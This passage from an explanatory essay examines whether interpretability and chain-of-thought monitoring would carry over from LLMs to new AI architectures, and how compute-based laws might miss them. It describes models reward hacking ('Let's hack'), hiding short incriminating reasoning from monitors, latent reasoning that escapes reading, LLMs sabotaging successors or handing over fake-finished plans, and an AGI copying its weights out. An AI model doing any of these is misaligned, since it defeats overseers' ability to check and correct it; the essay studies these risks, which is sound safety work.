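Retraining the same design lowered the average correlation by 0.05, and changing the design lowered it by only another 0.02. But the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features, which would presumably include any feature for deception, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

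Wang and colleagues also found that the two networks complete repeated patterns in essentially the same way. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a passage and "Ms" appears again later, both networks look up what followed "Ms" the first time. Mamba stores this information one token later than a transformer does, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An engineer who relied on a diagram of the transformer to find the information in Mamba would therefore look one token too early.

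These results are encouraging, but the experiments changed almost nothing except the network's structure. Mamba and the matching transformers had all learned to predict text, and Mamba is itself an LLM by the definition at the start of this section. The models were also small, with at most about seven billion weights. Researchers had to refit every tool to each network, so they would need access to any new system's internals and some examples of the behaviour they were looking for. A brain-like AGI that learned from reward would differ from an LLM in nearly everything these experiments kept the same.

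### Do different networks learn the same things?

Interpretability could carry over much further if all capable networks came to represent the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are heading in this direction. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, so one can measure how close together it places any two inputs. The researchers found that as vision models and language models get larger, these distances become more similar across models. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, people might be able to translate an unfamiliar system's activations into an LLM's, and from there into English.

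Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence that different networks form similar representations came from flaws in how people measured similarity. Suppose researchers show n items to two networks that describe each item with d numbers. On several common measures, the similarity expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wide networks look alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs, while two 80-layer networks offer 6,400, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

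Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling one network's items to see what scores chance alone would produce. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but networks still matched on which items are near neighbours. Chance can't easily explain this match, because if we list the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,001 items in two unrelated networks, only 10 in 1,000, or 1%, of the neighbours in one list should also appear in the other on average, however wide the networks are.

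*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. For each model, the researchers linked all the items together using the shortest possible total length of links. More capable models increasingly agreed about which items to link, even after the same correction for chance. The agreement was much weaker when the links also had to have the same lengths. A translator between two networks might therefore get the relations between ideas roughly right, but a probe or steering vector copied unchanged from one network to the other is unlikely to work.

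Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these disputes may come partly from testing different standards of similarity. They conclude that the training procedure and objective determine which standards separately trained models reliably meet. If they are right, a network with an unfamiliar architecture trained in the usual way may be easier to understand than one with a familiar architecture trained in a new way. Tools developed for LLMs might then work less well on a system that learned mainly from reward.

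There is much less evidence about systems that plan. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers had studied convergence in vision and language but had largely left open whether it extends to models that predict the results of actions. MuZero, LeCun's planners and brain-like AGI all depend on such models.

Networks that represent a situation in the same way may still use that representation differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared LLMs from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. A probe trained to predict when one model would be right was correct 66% of the time on other models, only about three percentage points better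 than always guessing the more common result. Removing the information that such a probe uses changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' predictions.

The exact figures are somewhat doubtful, because Usama and Chang used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues criticise, and networks with random weights scored higher on it than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). But a network is usually about as wide in its late layers as in its early ones, so width probably doesn't explain the fall from 0.875 to 0.274. The result matters because the models seem to differ most in how they choose what to do, which is what people who worry about scheming want to know.

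*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If something in an animal's brain responds to horses, and also to cows on a dark night, it's unclear whether it represents only horses or also badly lit cows. Similarly, a feature in an LLM that responds to lies might also respond to novels about liars. A matching feature in another system might respond to the novels but miss the lies, and researchers who had compared the two features only on novels wouldn't notice.

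### Reasoning that people can read

Reading the chain of thought depends on a model's design far more than the other methods do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works. Inside a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most about 100 dependent steps before it has to write a token. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of steps is about 200,000.

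A hard enough task therefore forces a transformer to write out some of its working. That working doesn't have to be in ordinary language, but models learn from human text in pre-training and tend to keep using words with their usual meanings. They often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, where they don't need to. Monitors that read this reasoning have caught models misbehaving, including some that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. But it is a weaker safeguard than reasoning the task requires, because a model could stop writing it out and still do the task.

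Monitoring a model's written reasoning has limits even on transformers. A model might write innocent-looking reasoning and do the incriminating part without writing it down, if that part is short enough. Some harmful actions also need very little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important jobs.

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its own internal numbers into its next round of computation instead of choosing a word and reading it back. It could then carry out a long chain of reasoning that never appears as text. Developers have a good reason to want this, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold more than 65,000. Recurrent networks could also do some reasoning in their running summaries without writing it out, although Mamba and RWKV restrict how the summary can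 change, which limits how much reasoning they can do this way.

Text diffusion models would change the chain of thought but might not remove it. Such a model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it over many passes. It could settle on a conclusion in an early pass and fill in the supporting steps later, so the finished text wouldn't show the order in which the model worked. A model with 30 layers that made 50 passes could go through 1,500 steps in a row before producing the final version. Developers could save and read all 50 drafts if they consisted of words, but if the drafts consisted of numbers until the last pass, most of the work would be as hard to read as latent reasoning.

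Moving from transformers to Mamba did little harm to probes and steering, but another change in architecture could make this method useless even if the training text and the reward stayed the same. This is one of the few places where architecture in the engineer's narrow sense makes a large difference to safety.

Developers can also lose readable reasoning without changing the network. Korbak and colleagues warn that extensive RL may make the text drift from ordinary English, since the reward depends only on the result. A penalty for long reasoning might teach a model to leave out important steps. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to make it look good whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning text, had fallen in its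 flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to track such losses. An LLM scores samples of another model's reasoning for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). Developers could use these scores to notice when the text is becoming less useful, but the scores can't make a model that reasons in numbers reason in text instead.

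A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accepts that such an argument can rely on the chain of thought only if leading AI systems continue to resemble LLMs with readable reasoning. Developers might have to adjust training to keep the reasoning readable, or train a second model to translate it into text. They would also have to show that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe using only reasoning it never writes down. A translator is worth trying, but checking its translations against what the system was doing would require interpretability methods that work on the new architecture.

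Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to adopt a new architecture. They accept that some loss of monitorability could be justified, because a method that slightly reduced it might greatly improve a model's motives. The harder case is an architecture that reduces monitorability and makes a model more capable without improving its motives, because competition would push companies to adopt it anyway.

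### Using LLMs to check their successors

Even if few methods carried over directly, LLMs could help people build and check the AI systems that replaced them. Byrnes doubts this would help much with brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 2* he discusses amplified oversight, in which a trusted, weaker AI supervises a stronger, untrusted one. Repeating this with each new generation might produce an AI that is both powerful and safe.

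Byrnes thinks people would have no suitable AI to start with. He considers LLMs trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make a huge difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. His judgement of LLMs' competence dates from 2025, and LLMs can now complete much longer tasks. They could also help without supervising the finished system, by running experiments on small versions of it, helping to build tools for reading its activations, or working on Byrnes's problem of what its reward function should be.

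Byrnes also worries that supervising a stronger AI could corrupt a weaker one. As the stronger AI learns, it will come up with new ideas and options, which may shift its motives. The weaker AI would have to learn the same ideas to judge what the stronger one was doing, so its own motives might shift as well. An LLM with fixed weights would be safer in this respect, because its developers could restore the original version before each check. But that version would have to learn the new ideas from notes, which he doubts an LLM can do.

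He also thinks spot checks would save very little work. If a brain-like AGI spent six months planning a company and made 10,000 decisions, a supervisor that checked one in a thousand would review only ten, but each would depend on what the AGI had learned over those six months. To judge any of them properly, the supervisor might have to repeat most of the project. This objection is strong for decisions about strategy but weaker for actions that are suspicious whatever the reason, such as copying the AGI's own weights to an outside computer, because a supervisor could object to those without understanding the business.

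The people who hope to use LLMs in this way acknowledge a condition that may be hard to meet. The LLMs must have no secret plan to sabotage the new system or give it their own goals, and they must also try their best at work that nobody can easily check and admit when it has failed. A plan for making a brain-like AGI safe would be extremely hard to check. An LLM that had learned to cheat, as some did in the reward-hacking studies, might hand over a plan that only looked finished, and its users might not find out until they had switched the new system on. More helpful LLMs would also speed up the construction of the new system, perhaps before anyone had made it safe.

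## Whether a new architecture is coming, and what laws would miss

Legislators, like safety researchers, have mostly worked with LLMs in mind. That was sensible if LLMs themselves become AGI, in which case nobody may ever need to find out whether Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI. But today's laws may not apply to another design that becomes AGI first.

### Why some researchers expect another design

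Yann LeCun, who wants to build safety limits into a planner, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling LLMs, which means making them larger and training them on more data. A common complaint is that present systems need far too much experience. The reporter who wrote Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* learned to drive in about 50 hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation, and one may still drive in circles. (The comparison flatters people a little, because a teenager has spent years learning to see and move before the first lesson.)

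LeCun's alternative compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot using one such model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, could move objects it had never seen before. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that LLMs alone can invent anything truly new. He compares an LLM to a net that more data can make denser but that will always have holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines LLMs with symbolic programs. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked its system for a strong, flexible and light sheet, and it suggested a lattice like a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's staff gave it the same problem.

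The evidence on whether a text predictor can learn how the world works is mixed. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found that its activations represented the board. Other researchers trained transformers that gave almost flawless driving directions for New York, but found that the models' internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

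In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the brain proves a better learning algorithm exists. The instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and people invented farming, science and computers using the same basic brain design. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but he is sure that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not. Nobody has found the algorithm in decades of trying, but he points out that people also took much longer than they needed to put wheels on suitcases. He guesses that the new design is 5 to 25 years away. His argument gives good reason to think that another route to general intelligence exists, but LLMs could still get there too.

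Many researchers share these doubts. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, for example, and AAAI (2025) warned that these people were self-selected. The question about scaling covered current approaches in general, not only LLMs, and people who think that scaling won't be enough can still disagree about how soon somebody will find what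 is missing.

### Why present methods may be enough

The AAAI report, which a panel prepared between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, listed long-term planning, continual learning and human-like memory among the weaknesses of current systems. Planning has improved a great deal since then, judging by the much longer software tasks that the leading models can now complete, but continual learning remains a weakness.

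*Transformer* attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to RL on verifiable rewards. This makes the argument about "present methods" harder to settle, because people who claimed in 2022 that predicting text would never be enough and people who expected LLMs to keep improving could both say that RL proved them right. Developers may also add memory and continual learning to LLMs, until people disagree about whether the result is still an LLM.

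Even the leading companies are allowing for the possibility that AGI will need new ideas. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling ended in 2025 and the field has returned to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

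LLMs might also invent their own successor. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, says an LLM good enough to do research could invent a way to learn continually, though he doubts this will happen soon. Byrnes expects LLMs to help researchers only in the way search engines and programming tools already do.

### Who is paying for the alternatives

By mid-2026, investors had put several billion dollars into companies that are trying other routes.

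| Company | Main approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, which LeCun launched | World-models and planning | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World-models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | RL from experience | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World-models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic hybrid | $13.5 million |

Flourish, which has $500 million, is looking to the brain instead. None of this shows that the alternatives work. AMI Labs raised its money with no plans for revenue, and Ineffable has no product. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's general-purpose world-models to GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. These models also need data that is much harder to find than text, so some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

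Ineffable's plan is the closest to what Byrnes fears, because its founder, David Silver, hopes to reach superintelligence without imitating people at all. Marblestone thinks an AI based on neuroscience might be quite dangerous too, and that people may have "dodged a bullet" when the first commercially successful systems learned from human text.

### If LLMs fail, is the danger distant?

Some people believe that LLMs can't become AGI and conclude that AGI is too far away to worry about. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He relied on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual mathematical form, if a paradigm has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is

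$$P(\text{lasts } x \text{ more years})=\frac{t}{t+x}$$

This follows if we have no idea how much of the paradigm's life has passed and treat every fraction as equally likely. The transformer is nine years old, so it will have a successor within three years only if more than three quarters of its life has passed, and the chance of that is one in four. In general, a paradigm that is t years old has a 25% chance of having a successor within the next t/3 years.

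| Chance that a successor has arrived | Transformers and LLMs (since 2017) | Deep learning (since 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | About 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |

Alexander uses the first two rows to argue that even a sceptic about LLMs should allow a 25% chance of the necessary breakthrough within three to five years. He doesn't mention the last row, which comes from the same rule and gives a 25% chance that transformers will have no successor before 2053.

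The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024. The chance of a successor reaches 25% after about 23 years if we count from the first neural networks, and after eight months if we count from chain of thought. He chose 2017 because sceptics such as LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, usually think the field went wrong with LLMs. That is a fair reason to use 2017 in a reply to them, but it doesn't make 2017 the right starting date.

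The rule also ignores everything else we know. Alexander thinks a successor will probably come sooner than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems will soon help them. But he also argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, which could delay a successor.

A bigger problem is that a breakthrough as important as the transformer might still not lead to AGI. If the next one had an even chance of being enough, the 25% would fall to 12.5%. Developing it would also take time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers to move much faster.

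So the calculation is a poor forecast but a good reply to the people he was answering. Anyone confident the danger is distant needs a reason to think no successor to LLMs will arrive soon, and doubts about LLMs don't provide one. Even Byrnes, who doubts AGI will come within five years, thinks 25 years would be soon enough to need urgent planning, since people save for retirement over longer periods than that. An LLM that never becomes AGI could still help someone make a weapon.

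Alexander expects a new paradigm to start wherever LLMs stall and to continue at about the same pace, in the same companies and on the same chips. Byrnes expects it to come from a small group that hardly anyone is watching. Current laws are much better suited to Alexander's scenario.

### Laws that count operations

Legislators mostly tried to identify the most powerful models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and for LLMs it has been a reasonable guide to ability.

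In the EU, developers have extra duties if their general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose by looking for at least 10²³ training operations, an ability to produce language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks. It allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't.

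California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that developers making less than $500 million have lighter duties. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, as another measure that would apply only to large frontier developers.

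Byrnes thinks training a brain-like AGI would take about a thousandth of the compute developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his estimate is about 2 × 10²².

| Legal line | Operations | Multiple of Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 5 |
| EU presumption of high impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | 500 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 5,000 |

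Byrnes imagines researchers using perhaps ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them would do about 10²² operations in two weeks, which roughly fits his estimate. The same chips would take 32 years to reach the EU's threshold for high impact capabilities, and more than 300 years to reach California's. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and knowing what was running in every giant data centre would help governments only a little.

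In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes bases his estimate on the brain. He starts with Carlsmith's range for the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and argues for the lower part of it. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, and Byrnes picks 1. That gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 10²³ over 30 years, whereas the top of Carlsmith's ranges would give about 10²⁶. Byrnes thinks a well-written program could need perhaps 100 times fewer operations still, because it wouldn't have to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The comparison is good, but he admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100.

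Under other assumptions, the same machine would exceed every legal threshold. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, an earlier post by Byrnes, discusses a forecast that starts from about 10²⁴ operations and multiplies by about 1,000, assuming that computers will use their operations less efficiently than brains do. The result is about 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold.

### Would the largest clusters get there first?

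A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that somebody will have a weaker, less efficient version of any new design before anyone has the complete one. Companies with huge clusters could make up for the inefficiency with more computing power, and might combine the early version with LLMs. The reader expected a large cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. If the first version needed 1,000 times more computing power than Byrnes estimates, it would need about as much as GPT-4, which is above the EU's threshold for high-impact capabilities but below California's threshold.

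The reader's evidence includes AlphaZero's progress at Go. The reader estimated that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. The reader also argued that modern LLMs rest on ideas that would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took years of work to develop.

Byrnes replies that most experiments happen on small clusters, so a start-up or university could easily find the new algorithm first and improve it with whatever computers it had. He expects researchers to work on efficiency early, while the design still looks unimpressive. He thinks that once the design does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of extra work.

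The reader seems more likely to be right about the first system, since companies with spare chips would have good reason to use them once a new design showed promise. Byrnes's own estimate for running an AGI on a gaming computer assumes people have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. But a threshold that covers the first system may miss later ones. Once the algorithm is widely known and cheaper to use, small groups could train dangerous systems of their own, and Byrnes doubts that the large companies would use their lead to protect everyone else.

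### Naming the method or naming the ability

Compute thresholds also assume that training ends before use begins. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing treaties on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warn that this separation may not last. For example, 10,000 copies of a system might keep learning as they work, pool what they learn, and each perform 10¹⁴ operations a second. If all of that counts as training, together they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 116 days, even if the system was far below it at release.

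Other conditions in these laws fit LLMs better than they fit a brain-like AGI. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still experimenting, so the exemption would cover the period that worries him. California's law does address internal use. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large frontier developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models, but a small laboratory below the threshold wouldn't have to.

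According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California defines catastrophic risk by its results, as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This definition would suit any architecture, except that the harm has to involve a "frontier model". A brain-like AGI trained with 2 × 10²² operations, too few to make it a frontier model, could kill a million people without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in a finding, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose such a risk in future and require further legislation.

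A rule based on what a system can do would in principle cover every design, and the EU comes closest to having one. Under EU law, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, however its developers trained it. The definition of general-purpose models that accompanies *Article 51* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act mentions self-supervision, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data, but only as one example of a training method. However, when the Commission considers designating a model, the first criteria in the Act's Annex XIII are its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data and its training compute. A small brain-like system would score low on most of these.

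Rules about ability are also harder to apply than rules about compute, because developers can estimate a system's compute in advance but nobody can test its abilities until it exists. Byrnes adds that a system that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later. He thinks such a system will go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and might do so in less than a week, so a test could come too late.

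A rule aimed only at LLMs would be worse, since it would give companies a reason to move to designs that may be more dangerous. Byrnes complains that researchers trying to replace LLMs already describe their work as more "controllable" or "robust", and can present campaigns against LLMs as support for that work.

Using both kinds of rule would avoid some of these problems. Governments could require developers to report large training runs in advance, and impose safety duties on any system that shows dangerous abilities in testing, whatever its size. To catch the small group that Byrnes has in mind, they would also have to watch researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to do this that it isn't worth discussing.
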